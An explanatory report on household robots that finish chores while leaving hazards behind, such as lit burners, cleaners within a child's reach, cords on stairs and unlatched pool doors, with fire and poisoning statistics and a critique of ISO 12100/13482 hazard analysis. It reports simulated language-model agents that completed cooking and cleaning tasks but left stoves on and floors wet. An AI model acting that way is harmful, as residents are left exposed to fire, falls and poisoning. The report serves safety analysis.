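# Deferred Hazards Household Robots Leave Behind After Completing a Task

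## What is a deferred hazard, and when is a robot's task over?

Household robots, which do chores such as tidying, cooking and laundry, can injure someone by striking them or dropping a load on them. A robot can also cause an injury while it is in another room, if it has finished a chore and left the home in a dangerous condition, such as with a lit burner, a cleaning product within a toddler's reach, a cord across the stairs or an unlatched door. "Deferred hazard" is a working name for such a condition, not an established term.

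In a hypothetical example, a resident asks the robot for soup at 18:00. At 18:02 the robot lights a burner under a pan. At 18:08 it pours the soup into a bowl, puts the pan back on the lit burner and wipes up a splash, leaving a patch of floor wet. At 18:10 it sets the bowl on the table and its software marks the task complete. At 18:20 it plugs itself into its dock and stays there, with every part in working order, while the burner remains on. By 18:35 the last of the soup has boiled away. At 18:50 a cloth hanging beside the pan catches fire, and by 18:55 the resident, asleep in the next room, is breathing smoke. The action, lighting the burner, came at 18:02, the task ended at 18:10 and the harm came at 18:55.

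Simulated robots already leave deferred hazards behind. In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran language-model agents through ordinary household tasks. An agent told to "cook some food" did so and left the stove on. Another cleaned the floor and left water on it, and others took food from the refrigerator and left the door open. Nobody had asked for anything dangerous, and the simulator counted the cooking as a success.

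A robot's planner chooses its sequence of actions. Today the planner is often a language model or a model that takes in images as well as text. It works with states, each of which describes the home and the robot at one moment (burner on, pan on burner, bowl in cupboard), and each action turns one state into the next. The goal specifies which states are acceptable, here any state with hot soup on the table, including many in which the burner is on. An obligation adds a requirement that the goal leaves out, which a trigger opens and which stays open until a stated condition holds. For example, lighting the burner opens an obligation, and turning the burner off discharges it.

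### The definition

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general machine-safety standard ISO 12100, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard", and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. In the soup case, the lit burner is the hazard, the resident's presence within reach of fire and smoke is the hazardous situation, the burning cloth is the hazardous event, and the smoke causes the harm. A note in the standard allows for exposure that causes harm "immediately or over a period of time", so the definitions can cover a delay of 53 minutes. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the second edition, keeps the wording of all four definitions. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a later draft that was open for comment until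 14 September 2026.

A deferred hazard is a dangerous condition that a robot's action creates or worsens and that can injure someone after the action is over.

The definition depends on the action, not on the task. The burner becomes a deferred hazard when the robot's hand leaves the knob at 18:02, even though the robot stands at the stove for the next few minutes. During those minutes the burner is attended, which means that a capable person or the robot is present to watch it and able to correct it. Whether the robot has *left the hazard behind* depends on when the task ends.

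"Someone" means a person. ISO 12100 excludes damage to domestic animals, property and the environment, while ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the standard for personal care robots (ISO 13482), includes pets and property where appropriate. Under the narrower definition, an overflowing sink counts as a hazard because somebody may slip, not because the water may warp the floorboards.

Whether a robot creates or worsens a hazard depends on how the home after its action compares with the same home without that action. A robot creates a hazard when it lights a burner, and worsens one when it drags a cord already lying in the hallway across the top stair. It can also worsen a hazard without touching it, for example by calling the cook to the table while a pan is frying, which leaves the flame unattended.

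A burner that the resident left on falls outside the definition, even if the robot passes it on its way to the laundry. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test of planners in simulated homes, draws the line more widely. It uses six kinds of hazard, and the agent must correct any that is present before taking another step toward its goal, whoever caused it. There is a good case for that rule, since a fire is as dangerous whoever lit the burner. But the narrower definition is easier to apply, because a robot can keep a list of the actions it has commanded, whereas it has to recognise other people's hazards by sight. The definition does not settle whether a robot that sees the resident's burner should turn it off.

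### What completes the harm

Deferred hazards differ in what still has to happen before someone gets hurt.

A lit burner can eventually hurt people in the home even if nobody does anything further, because they are already exposed to it. A running tap can likewise overflow the sink and ruin the floor without anyone's help, but an injury usually requires someone to step in the water.

A bottle of drain cleaner on a low shelf can sit there for a month without hurting anyone, until a child finds it. Similarly, a cord on the stairs can cause harm only when someone comes down. Such hazards cause harm at no set time, so an hour without injury is weak evidence that the next hour will be safe.

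An unlatched door is hazardous because it lets a child reach a danger that was there before the robot came, such as cellar steps, a pool or a street. The door itself isn't hot, sharp or poisonous, so a robot inspecting it can recognise the hazard only if it knows what is beyond the door.

The sorting applies to routes to harm, and one object can have several. A burner can start a fire by itself or burn the hand of a child who reaches up to it. The open refrigerator in the tests by Huang and colleagues causes harm only if the food has time to spoil and a person then eats it. The sorting gives a designer a first idea of what the robot is obliged to do. If time alone can cause the harm, the robot has to act before some deadline. If the harm happens when a person arrives, the robot has to act before anyone comes, which may be in a minute or next week. If the robot has opened a path, it has to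 close the path again before someone takes it.

### Collisions, faults and dangerous orders

In November 2026, The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reported that a young child in a South Korean restaurant suffered second-degree burns after colliding with a serving robot that was carrying hot soup. If staff had taken the robot off the floor a minute earlier, the collision would not have happened. The invented evening also involves soup, but taking the household robot out of the home at 18:20 would leave the burner as it was and remove one of the two parties who could have turned it off.

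A fault inside the robot can also injure someone hours after the work is done, so delay alone does not distinguish a deferred hazard. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state". A damaged battery cell that catches fire in the dock overnight fits that definition. The dangerous condition is in the machine, and the remedy is repair. On the soup evening, the dangerous condition is in the kitchen, and a technician who took the robot apart would find nothing wrong with the hardware. A fault can also produce a deferred hazard, as when a worn gripper slips and leaves the knob half turned.

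Dangerous instructions are harder to separate from deferred hazards. *MADRA* (2025), a work on risk-aware planning, pairs unsafe instructions with safe ones. The unsafe ones include spilling water on the kitchen floor and leaving it, and storing medication on the kitchen counter. A robot that obeyed either would leave a deferred hazard, so the categories overlap. They differ in where a safeguard can catch the problem. A filter can reject "spill water and leave it" before the robot moves, but it has no reason to reject "clean the floor", because the water is only a by-product of doing the job.

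The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It lists four risk situations for robots: malicious input, a harmless task with a hazard in its surroundings, a departure from the intended action, and a hazard that persists after the task has nominally succeeded. It describes them as overlapping. The soup evening fits both the second and the fourth, because the stove was a hazard in the surroundings of a harmless task and remained dangerous after the task had succeeded.

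### Three cases that strain the definition

If a resident asks a robot to make stock that simmers for three hours, leaving the burner lit when the robot finishes is part of the request. The lit burner still meets the definition of a deferred hazard, because it can injure someone whether or not anyone wanted it lit. Requiring the robot to turn the burner off before finishing would ruin the stock, so the sensible requirement is that the burner be either off or attended. While the resident is in the kitchen, this obligation remains open, but nobody has broken it. If the resident goes out with the burner still lit, the pot becomes a hazard left behind.

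Household robots often finish a task with an appliance still running. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a four-minute demonstration in which the robot Helix 02 unloaded a dishwasher, reloaded it and ended by starting it again. A rule that every appliance must be off at the end of a task would fail the robot, even though starting the dishwasher was part of its task.

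A wet floor that dries in ten minutes is a short-lived deferred hazard. The patch the robot wiped at 18:08 can make someone fall until about 18:18, when the hazard ends without anyone having acted. The obligation is to keep people off the patch, or at least warn them, until it dries. An inspector would record a hazard at 18:10 but not at 18:20, although the resident could have slipped at 18:12 in either case.

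In ISO's vocabulary, a knife is a hazard wherever it lies because it is a potential source of harm. Whether a robot creates a *dangerous condition* by leaving it on a kitchen counter depends on who may come across it. In a home with only two adults who cook every day, a knife lying flat on the counter is ordinary, and calling it a deferred hazard would make the term useless because nearly every object in the room would qualify. If a three-year-old grandchild visits on Saturday, the knife becomes a deferred hazard even though it hasn't moved. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 similarly tells designers to consider foreseeable exposure of other people, including visitors and children.

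So "can injure someone" has to mean someone who may foreseeably be there. The definition then depends on the household, and the robot needs information about who lives in the home and who is expected. Fixed hazard lists don't require this information because they treat every home alike. *MADRA*, for example, marks medication on the counter as unsafe in all homes. If a robot has no information about the household, wrongly marking something as unsafe is probably better than missing a hazard.

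### When the task is over

The machine-safety standard ISO 12100 doesn't define when a robot's task ends. It uses "task" to mean something people do on or near the machine, such as setting or cleaning it, and has no matching term for the robot's own chore. Developers and testers have to choose when the chore is over, and their choice determines which hazards count as left behind. The table applies five interpretations of when a task ends to the soup evening, with small changes to the story where necessary.

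| The task ends when | Time | Left behind |
|---|---|---|
| the goal is reached: soup on the table | 18:10 | lit burner, wet floor |
| the robot is in its dock | 18:20 | lit burner |
| the battery runs out during cooking | 18:06 | lit burner, full pan, a dead robot at the stove |
| the resident cancels the request | 18:05 | lit burner, full pan |
| the resident takes over at the stove | 18:10 | wet floor, if the robot has not mentioned it |

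Tests usually treat a task as over when the robot reaches its goal. Huang and colleagues, for example, end the task when the simulator registers success and then examine the final state for hazards. For a robot in a real home, docking is the more natural endpoint, but it is misleading. ISO 13482 defines a "safe state" as a condition of the robot in which it presents no impending hazard, and a robot on its charger can meet that definition even while the kitchen is on fire.

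Charging can either interrupt a robot's task or end it. According to *NEO*, 1X's page for its humanoid home robot, the robot runs for four hours, plugs itself in when it needs charge, and regains an hour of running time in six minutes. A robot that left a lit stove for six minutes to charge and then came back would have interrupted its task, but if its planner dropped the task when the charger connected, the task would have ended with the burner on. 1X also invites owners to schedule chores and "come back to a cleaner home", so nobody may be in the house to notice the burner.

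A robot can discharge an obligation by handing it over to a person, provided that the person knows about it and can act on it. Fortune (2026) reported that, for complicated chores, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes control of NEO's body and cameras. While the employee is connected and the robot is in the kitchen, the burner is attended, because the employee can see it and use the robot's hands to turn it off. Once the session ends, the employee can do neither, and nobody holds the obligation unless the employee passes it back to the robot or on to the resident.

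Tasks that end in failure are easy to overlook, but they are not rare. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that robots from the company Figure completed the whole task in 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A test that inspected only those successes would miss any hazards left by the other 44%. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, which are less likely than kitchen work to leave something burning.

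Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in the Berkeley position paper *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a safety obligation should persist across tasks until the home is safe, because completing, cancelling or switching a task does not undo what the robot has already done. Their example is a robot that abandons a request while carrying a filled container and still has to put it down safely. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also calls for safety checks throughout the task and once more at its close, with the final check covering clean-up and hand-over.

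The two proposals give different results for the simmering pot. At 18:10 the resident is in the kitchen, the burner is attended, and a final check passes. At 18:30 the resident goes out. A check tied to task end is already complete by then, but an obligation of the kind Tsai and colleagues describe is still open. "Task end" is therefore best used only to describe when the robot, or the test that scores it, treats the task as finished. A developer can move that moment from the table to the dock so that the wet floor no longer counts as a deferred hazard, but this does not make the floor safer for the resident who crosses the kitchen at 18:12.

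## How do a burner, a bottle, a cord or a door left behind turn into an injury?

On the soup evening, the fire started 48 minutes after the burner was lit. Most of that delay was the time the soup took to boil away. If the pan had held frying oil, the fire could have started before the robot reached its dock. Most of the evidence on burners, bottles, cords and doors comes from homes where people did the chores.

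### The burner

Water keeps a pan near 100 °C until it has all boiled off. Oil keeps getting hotter until its vapour catches fire without a spark, which fire researchers call auto-ignition. In *The Character of Residential Cooktop Fires*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021) produced such fires at NIST, the US measurement and standards institute. They heated corn oil in steel pans 9.7 to 26 cm wide on an electric coil that drew about 1.2 kW at its highest setting. The oil gave off a thickening cloud of fine droplets, then ignited. In the widest pan, a layer of oil 7 mm deep produced flames almost 1.4 m high and a peak heat release rate of 110 kW.

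The burner goes on feeding the fire after ignition. Hu and colleagues describe the pan with an energy balance:

$$\dot{m} H_g = Q_b + Q_s$$

Here $\dot{m}$ is the rate at which oil turns to vapour, $H_g$ is the heat needed to warm and vaporise each kilogram, $Q_b$ is the heat arriving from the burner and $Q_s$ is the heat arriving from the flames. Before ignition, $Q_s$ is zero and all the heat comes from the burner. After ignition, heat from both the burner and the flames vaporises oil that feeds the fire, and a bigger fire raises $Q_s$ further. In the smallest pan, 50 g of corn oil on an energised coil burned at a peak rate 5.4 times that of the same amount lit with a torch on a cold coil, and 3.1 times that of gasoline. Turning off the burner is therefore worthwhile even after the pan has caught fire.

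A pan fire becomes a kitchen fire when it spreads, often to the cabinets above the stove. Hu and colleagues cite fire models in which a fire in a small kitchen must reach about 300 kW to set off a home sprinkler, nearly three times the output of their largest pan fire. So a sprinkler may not open until the cabinets are burning.

Kitchen items other than oil can also catch fire on a cooktop. For a series of cooktop tests, Hanks and Gorbett (2023) picked nine items to represent what usually ignites first in kitchen fires: three pans of oil, a pizza box, a cotton dish towel, a roll of paper towels, a nylon spatula, a toaster and a plastic storage container. A robot clearing a counter handles most of these, and it could set one down on a coil that is off but still hot. In *Home Cooking Fires*, a report for the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), Hall and McGree (2023) note that an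 electric burner takes time to cool and that people can miss that it is on. Households with electric ranges had 2.4 times as many reported cooking fires, per household, as those with gas. For a robot, "the knob is at off" and "the burner is safe to touch" are separate conditions, because the burner stays hot for some minutes after it is turned off.

NFPA's *Home Fires Involving Cooking Equipment* (2017) cites the best-known figure on timing, a 1999 finding by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) that 83% of frying fires began within the first 15 minutes of cooking. The 15 minutes run from the start of cooking, so there may be much less time left when a robot finishes frying. If the robot in the soup example had started frying at 18:02, any fire would probably have begun by 18:17, three minutes before it docked. The figure covers only pans that caught fire, so it doesn't show how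 likely a pan left on a low flame is to ignite. It also doesn't apply to soup or stock, where the water has to boil off first.

Unattended cooking is the leading cause of home cooking fires in the United States. NFPA attributes 25% of these fires and 43% of the resulting deaths in 2020–2024 to unattended equipment, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *NFPA* (2025). Hall and McGree put the shares at 28% and 48% for 2017–2021, when cooking fires averaged 158,400 a year and killed an average of 470 people annually. That works out to about five deaths per 1,000 fires from unattended cooking, compared with about two per 1,000 other cooking fires.

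NFPA's "unattended" category includes cooks who stepped away and meant to come back. A closer match for a robot that has left a burner on and returned to its dock is equipment "unintentionally turned on or not turned off", which accounted for 7% of the fires and 11% of the deaths in 2017–2021. That category also includes knobs that somebody bumped.

The U.S. Fire Administration's *Cooking Fires in Residential Buildings (2017-2019)* (2021) classes 93% of cooking fires as confined to the pan or other cooking vessel. Among the 7% that spread, which caused nearly all the deaths, investigators listed unattended equipment in 37% and equipment accidentally turned on or not turned off in 12%. The agency counts far fewer deaths than NFPA does, at 165 a year for 2017–2019 and 125 for 2023, the latest year in its *Residential Building Cooking Fire Trends (2014-2023)*. Both bodies use the same federal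 system of incident reports and estimate similar numbers of fires, so the disagreement lies in how they scale up a small number of recorded deaths. The death totals are rough, but it is much better established that neglected stoves cause a disproportionate share of the serious fires, because both bodies find this.

According to Hall and McGree, two-thirds of the people killed by cooking fires were outside the area where the fire began, and more than a quarter were asleep. People aged 85 and over died at 5.5 times the rate of the whole population. More than half of the survivors who were injured were hurt while trying to control the fire themselves. Shutting the burner off early means the resident doesn't have to decide whether to fight a fire. For a small oil fire, NFPA advises sliding a lid over the pan, turning off the burner and leaving the lid on until the pan is completely cool.

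#### Stoves that limit themselves

Some stoves can prevent a fire even if everyone forgets that a burner is on. UL 858, the US safety standard for household electric ranges, now requires new coil ranges to keep cooking oil from igniting. In one version of the test, described in the National Apartment Association's *Safety First*, half a cup of oil in a cast-iron pan must not ignite within 30 minutes on the high setting. In the other, the average temperature of a dry cast-iron pan must not exceed 385 °C over the same period.

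*Investigation of Residential Cooktop Ignition Prevention Technologies* (Hamins, Kim and Bundy, 2018) reports more than 100 experiments on devices meant to prevent ignition on stoves. The experiments covered four gas cooktops sold in Asia, a US electric coil stove and an add-on for coil burners. Most of the designs used a bimetal switch, a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and opens a circuit at a set temperature. The devices could prevent ignition on both gas and electric stoves, though some were more reliable than others.

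There is less evidence from actual kitchens. Japan introduced a 250 °C limit for gas cooktops in 2008, and reported gas-stove fires there fell by 38% between 2007 and 2012, according to industry figures that Hamins and colleagues quote. The timing fits, but this before-and-after comparison has no control group, and many kitchens in 2012 would still have had older stoves. Old stoves are also the main limit on the American standard, which covers only new coil ranges.

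A temperature limit keeps oil below its ignition point but leaves the burner on, so a child can still burn a hand on the coil. Add-on timers end the hazard by cutting the power after a set period. Motion-sensor switches cut it when nobody is moving about the kitchen, but if the sensor responds to anything that moves, a robot wiping the counter will keep an otherwise unattended stove on.

### The bottle

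A child who finds a cleaning product on a low shelf can open it and swallow or spray it within seconds. In the United States, the children most at risk are one and two years old. Rebecca McAdams, lead author of a study in *Pediatrics*, explains in Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Study Finds Household Cleaning Products Remain a Leading Source of Child Injury* (2026) that children this age put things in their mouths and cannot read labels.

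US poison centres, which give advice by phone, handled 87,031 cases of children aged five and under being exposed to household cleaners in 2024, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. Cleaners were the largest category for that age group, at about 10% of the substances involved. Across all substances, 97% of exposures in children under six were non-toxic, minimally toxic or had at most a minor effect. Household cleaners were not among the ten categories with the most deaths in that age group in 2020–2024.

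The more serious cases reach emergency departments. The *Pediatrics* study estimated 240,800 visits by children aged five and under between 2007 and 2022, about 15,000 a year, and hospitals admitted 7% of the children. Swallowing was the most common route of exposure. Spray bottles accounted for 28% of the injuries, mostly to the eyes, and in nearly a quarter of the spray-bottle cases another person had sprayed the child. A bottle on a shelf too high for a toddler may still be within easy reach of a six-year-old sibling who could spray them.

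Other things that robots tidy are involved in fewer cases than cleaners but are more deadly. Pain medicines were involved in 78,993 of the 2024 cases among young children, slightly fewer than cleaners, but they caused 42 of the 189 single-substance deaths in 2020–2024. Batteries caused 18. A robot that locks away the bleach but leaves a resident's tablets on the bedside table has left out the more lethal hazard.

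The hospital's researchers advise parents to store cleaners up high and out of sight, preferably in a locked cabinet, and to put them away immediately after every use. This is sensible advice for robots too: once a robot takes a bottle out, it is responsible for putting it away immediately after use. The study's published figures don't separate bottles that someone had just used from bottles in their usual place under the sink, so we can't use them to estimate how many injuries prompt tidying would prevent.

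The researchers also tell parents to keep products in their original containers. When a robot pours bleach into a bowl to mop a floor, the bleach no longer has a cap or a warning label, and any left in the bowl remains a hazard after the robot puts the bottle back in the cabinet.

Safer packaging can help prevent some of these injuries. Makers introduced single-use detergent packets in 2012, and injuries from them rose quickly, peaked in 2015 and then declined through 2022. McAdams says that the decline "may be due to" safety measures such as child-resistant, opaque containers and bitter-tasting films that dissolve slowly. Several changes came together and parents were also hearing warnings, so it is hard to tell what caused the decline. The American Cleaning Institute, an industry body, responded to the study by saying that exposures of children under six to liquid laundry packets fell by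 12% between 2012 and 2024, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Danger at Home*. Despite these declines, packets were still the leading source of detergent injuries in 2022.

Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New National Study Finds Decrease in Pediatric Injuries Associated with Household Cleaners* (2010) reports 267,269 injured children for 1990–2006 and a 46% fall in injuries over the period. If that fall was roughly steady, there were about 11,000 injuries a year by 2006. The later average of 15,000 would then mean that injuries rose again, and the arrival of packets is one plausible reason.

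A child-resistant cap only partly protects against forgetfulness, because somebody has to remember to screw it back on. A robot that leaves the cap loose removes that protection, even if the bottle stays where it was. Many spray bottles have no child-resistant closure at all, and the *Pediatrics* researchers want packaging standards to require one.

### The cord on the stairs

A cord left across the top stair can trip someone and send them down the whole flight. Everyone who uses the stairs is at risk, adults as well as children. The danger is greatest for people who can't see the step, for example because they are carrying a laundry basket or walking in the dark, and for frail people, who would be hurt more by the same fall.

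How soon it happens depends on traffic. Suppose that each trip over the cord carries a chance $p$ of a fall, and that the trips are independent. The chance of at least one fall in $n$ trips is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If $p$ were 1%, an invented figure, and people made ten trips a day, the cumulative chance would be about 10% after one day and 50% after a week. Real trips would not be independent, because someone who notices the cord will usually step over it or pick it up. The first trip is therefore the most dangerous, which is a reason to clear the stairs before the robot does anything else, even if the chance on any single trip is small. The same formula applies to a toddler passing a low shelf.

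Stair falls that begin with something left on a step are harder to count than fires that begin at a neglected stove. An investigator can usually still examine the burner knob and the pan after a fire, but a fall patient is treated in hospital while the cord is at home, where a relative may already have put it away. The cleaning-product study drew on a US sample of emergency visits that records injuries by consumer product. Tripping on a vacuum cord and landing on the stairs involves two products, but the cord is recorded only if the patient noticed and mentioned it and someone wrote it down.

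Objects can also be wrongly blamed for a fall. A shoe found at the foot of the stairs may have had nothing to do with the fall, or may have come off the person who fell. Even when somebody did trip on a cord, better light or a handrail might have prevented the fall. The percentage of stair falls recorded as "due to objects" therefore depends heavily on who asked and how soon, and could be too high or too low.

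One design solution is to remove the cord. A battery-powered vacuum cleaner cannot leave a cable across the landing, though the machine itself can still end up on the stairs. A self-retracting cord helps only if the user unplugs it first.

### The unlatched door

Swimming pools are the best-documented danger that an unlatched door can expose. Drowning is the leading cause of death for American children aged one to four. CPSC (2026) counted an average of 376 drowning deaths a year in pools or spas among children under 15 in 2021–2023. Nearly 80% of these children were under five, and over 70% of the drownings happened at the home of the child or of a relative, friend or neighbour. In 2020–2022, children aged one to three made up 68% of the deaths (CPSC, 2025).

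A door left open leads to a drowning only if a child gets through it, no other barrier stands between the door and the water, and no adult is watching. CPSC's *Most Drowning Fatalities Occurred in a Residential Setting*, which covers 2015–2017, attributes many of the deaths to a gap in adult supervision. A drowning attributed to poor supervision can also have been caused by an open door.

CPSC's published totals also include children who were already in the water with permission, and do not separately count those who came through a door left unlatched. The 376 deaths are therefore an upper limit for this route to a pool or spa in the United States, and the true number is lower by an unknown amount. Injuries involving an unlatched front door that opens onto a street would need a separate count.

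The agency does not report how long children take to get from the door to the water, but the walk is short for a toddler in a house with a pool a few steps from the back door. At first, pushing the door until it latches is enough to fix the problem. After the child has gone through, closing it makes matters worse, because the child may be unable to get back in and an adult loses the one visible clue that the child went outside. A robot returning late to close a door therefore has to find out where the child is first.

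CPSC recommends "layers of protection" for pools, including covers, door alarms, and self-closing, self-latching devices on gates and on doors that lead to the water. A self-latching gate works even if no one remembers to shut it, while an alarm helps only if someone is home to hear it and act. CPSC's recommendation gives no measured effect for either, so the case for them rests on how they work. The latch is easy to defeat. A robot carrying wet towels may prop the gate open with a chair to free its hands, and the gate then can't latch until the robot takes the chair away.

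Garden furniture that a robot has stacked neatly against a pool fence can be a hazard even with the gate shut, because a child could climb it to get over the fence. CPSC recently recalled about five million above-ground pools after several children drowned, because straps on the outside of the pools could give a child a foothold for climbing in.

### Why human rates are not robot rates

No simple correction converts human injury rates into robot injury rates. NFPA traces 25% of cooking fires to unattended equipment, but a designer needs to know what share of unattended stoves start a fire. Calculating that would require counting the many burners that people leave on without consequence, which fire services never hear about.

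The expected number of injuries is the number of times a hazard arises multiplied by the chance that each occurrence hurts someone. A robot can change both factors. People sometimes forget to turn off a burner at the end of a task, while a robot may never leave one on, or may do so every evening in every home that runs the same software. The chance of injury may also change, because a person who walks away from a pan may remember it later, but a resident whose robot did the cooking may not know a burner was lit.

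Human statistics are more useful for the physical side of the problem, because oil heats at the same speed whether a person or a robot turned the knob, and the danger a bottle poses to a toddler doesn't depend on who left it out. The table therefore compares the four cases by how they cause harm. The delay in the burner's row can serve as a starting point for setting a deadline in a formal requirement.

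| Left behind | What completes the harm | Typical delay | Reversibility | Governed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit burner | heat alone, once oil is hot enough or a pan has boiled dry | most frying fires start within 15 minutes of the start of cooking; longer while water remains | full until ignition, apart from the time the burner takes to cool; turning it off still weakens a fire | a deadline |
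| Cleaning product in reach | a young child finds it and swallows or sprays it | none fixed; seconds once the child has it open | full until the child gets to it | a person's arrival |
| Cord on the stairs | someone walks over it and trips | until the next trip on the stairs, or a later one | full until the fall | a person's arrival |
| Unlatched door to a pool | a child goes through while nobody is watching | none fixed; then a short walk | full until the child is through; closing the door afterwards can make things worse | a person's arrival |

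## Why do hazard analyses centred on the machine rarely record these hazards?

A machine-centred hazard analysis starts from the robot's parts, energy and motion and works outwards to the people they could hurt. One common example is the risk assessment in ISO 12100, which ISO 13482 applies to personal care robots. Another is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace what follows. Either method allows an analyst to record a burner left on as a hazard but provides little reason to do so.

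### How the two analyses work

ISO/TR 23482-2 (ISO, 2019), a guide to applying ISO 13482, explains the ISO 12100 procedure for robot makers. The maker first sets the robot's limits, which cover where it will work, what it will do and who will use it. Within those limits, the maker looks for hazards, using the list in ISO 13482 as a checklist and the more general list in ISO 12100 for less common ones. The maker then estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the maker changes the design, adds safeguards if the new design is still too risky, and relies on warnings and instructions only for the risks that remain. The maker repeats this process until every remaining risk is acceptable.

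The guide estimates risk using a chart with four questions. Would the injury be slight or serious? Is the person exposed rarely and briefly, or often and for long periods? How likely is the hazardous event? Could the person notice it and get away in time? The answers give an index from 1 to 6, where 5 and 6 mean high risk, and the maker decides how high an index to accept.

The chart would give the burner left on during the soup evening a high risk rating, because smoke can kill, the resident is in the next room the whole time, and a sleeping person won't notice the fire early enough to escape. So the chart can rate a burner left on, but only if somebody has already entered it in the table.

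Engineers usually carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) once they have a detailed design. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini et al., 2014) shows part of one for a search-and-rescue robot. Under remote-controlled navigation, it lists a critical failure, "no input", which is caused by a camera that doesn't work and remedied by a repair. Every row starts from a failure of this kind.

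### The soup task, row by row

The rows below are invented, but an analyst who took both procedures through the soup task could plausibly write them.

| Step | Risk assessment under ISO 12100 | FMEA | Where the burner appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:02, lights the burner | arm traps a hand against the stove; flame burns someone beside the robot | wrist motor stalls and the burner stays off | as a flame near the robot |
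| 18:08, pours the soup and puts the pan back | hot soup scalds someone | gripper loses force and drops the pan | as the place where the pan goes |
| 18:08, wipes up the splash | robot skids on the wet floor | wheel sensor misreads the distance travelled | nowhere |
| 18:10, serves the bowl | arm strikes the seated resident | camera misjudges the table edge and the bowl falls | nowhere |
| 18:20, docks | battery overheats; someone trips over the robot | charging contact wears out | nowhere |
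| 18:50, the cloth catches fire | no row | no row | nowhere |

The burner stops appearing in the hazard analysis at 18:08, when the robot puts the pan back and turns to the splash. Until then, the flame is close to the robot's arm and the pan in its gripper, so rows about either one mention it. After that, every row is about something the robot is doing elsewhere.

The wrist motor stall at 18:02 is harmless because the burner stays off. If the motor stalled while the robot was turning the burner off, it could cause a fire. The FMEA has no row for that failure because turning the burner off was not a step in the task.

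Experience might well lead an analyst to add the stove burner to the table anyway, but a less experienced colleague could complete every row and miss it. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that lists of prompts can look so complete that manufacturers wrongly believe their assessments are complete too.

### What ISO 13482 covers

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 groups hazards under 15 headings: battery charging, stored energy, start-up, static electricity, the robot's shape, emissions, electromagnetic interference, stress and posture, motion, durability, incorrect autonomous decisions, moving components, people's lack of awareness of the robot, environmental conditions, and navigation errors. The draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has 14. It puts battery hazards under stored energy and replaces the heading for moving components with one for power-train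 components, but the headings are otherwise much the same.

| | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | personal care robots | service robots, personal and professional |
| Heading on decisions | "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" | "autonomous decisions and actions" |
| Property and pets | included where appropriate | scope "limited primarily to human safety" |
| Cleaning robots | not named among the exclusions | excluded where their own standards cover them |

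The definitions in the 2014 edition are mostly about what the surroundings could do to the robot, although "environmental conditions" could be read to include a lit stove. A "safety-related obstacle" is something that "can cause harm if it comes into contact or collision with the robot". A "safety-related surface condition" is a floor on which the robot might roll over or slip. These definitions cover a cord on the stairs that the robot might run into and a wet kitchen floor on which it might skid, but not a resident who slips on the same floor after the robot has left.

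The 2014 edition also requires the maker to consider uncertainty about the "safety-related objects" that a servant robot handles. The standard defines such an object as a person, animal or piece of property "to be protected from harm", which describes a vase better than a poisonous product such as drain cleaner.

#### The clause on autonomous decisions

A burner left on fits best under the standard's heading on autonomous decisions. According to the 2019 guide, the maker must judge carefully which decisions and actions a robot can carry out by itself without unacceptable risk of harm. The maker keeps full responsibility for those actions, and a user who uses the robot as intended is not responsible for harm from its decisions. Elsewhere, the 2014 edition requires the maker to consider wrong decisions when identifying possible hazards.

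Lighting a burner is an autonomous action, so the maker has to decide whether a robot may do it unsupervised. An analyst who took that duty seriously should ask who will turn the burner off. But the word "incorrect" in the 2014 heading gives analysts an excuse to read the clause narrowly. On the soup evening, none of the robot's decisions was incorrect by the standard of its goal, which was hot soup on the table. The draft drops the word from the heading, which at least removes that excuse.

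Both editions spend about eight pages on robot motion and about one on autonomous decisions. The 2019 guide predicted that ISO would probably expand the clause on autonomous decisions as robots became more autonomous, but the 2024 draft did not lengthen it.

#### Property, cleaning robots and the second edition

Under the 2014 edition, an analyst could record the burner as a threat to the kitchen, even if the house was empty. The draft's narrower scope weakens that reason for recording it. The burner still counts as a threat to people, but the analyst now has to think of someone who might be at home.

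The draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that come under separate standards. ISO 13482 might therefore not apply to a single-purpose mopping robot that leaves a wet floor. This may change little in practice, because the 2019 guide already put robot vacuum cleaners in a separate category from personal care robots. The draft still covers a humanoid that both cooks and mops, because a robot with several uses is in scope if any one of them is.

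The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, became a registered final draft on 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026. The 2014 edition therefore remained current, and the new edition's final wording may differ from the 2024 draft. Another ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set out what service and industrial robots have in common, but it was only a working draft in April 2026.

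### What published assessments record

The 2019 guide works through an assessment of a mobile servant robot that helps elderly people at home. The robot is about 1.5 m tall, weighs 150 kg and has one arm. It fetches objects, pours drinks and takes dirty cups back to the kitchen, almost entirely without human help.

The example also narrows the robot's limits, partly to make the assessment easier. The home has no steps, and the robot handles only non-hazardous objects, which rules out knives and very hot things. The robot could still spill a drink, but these limits exclude most deferred hazards, such as a hot pan put back, drain cleaner left out or a cord dropped on the stairs, so the assessment has no rows for them.

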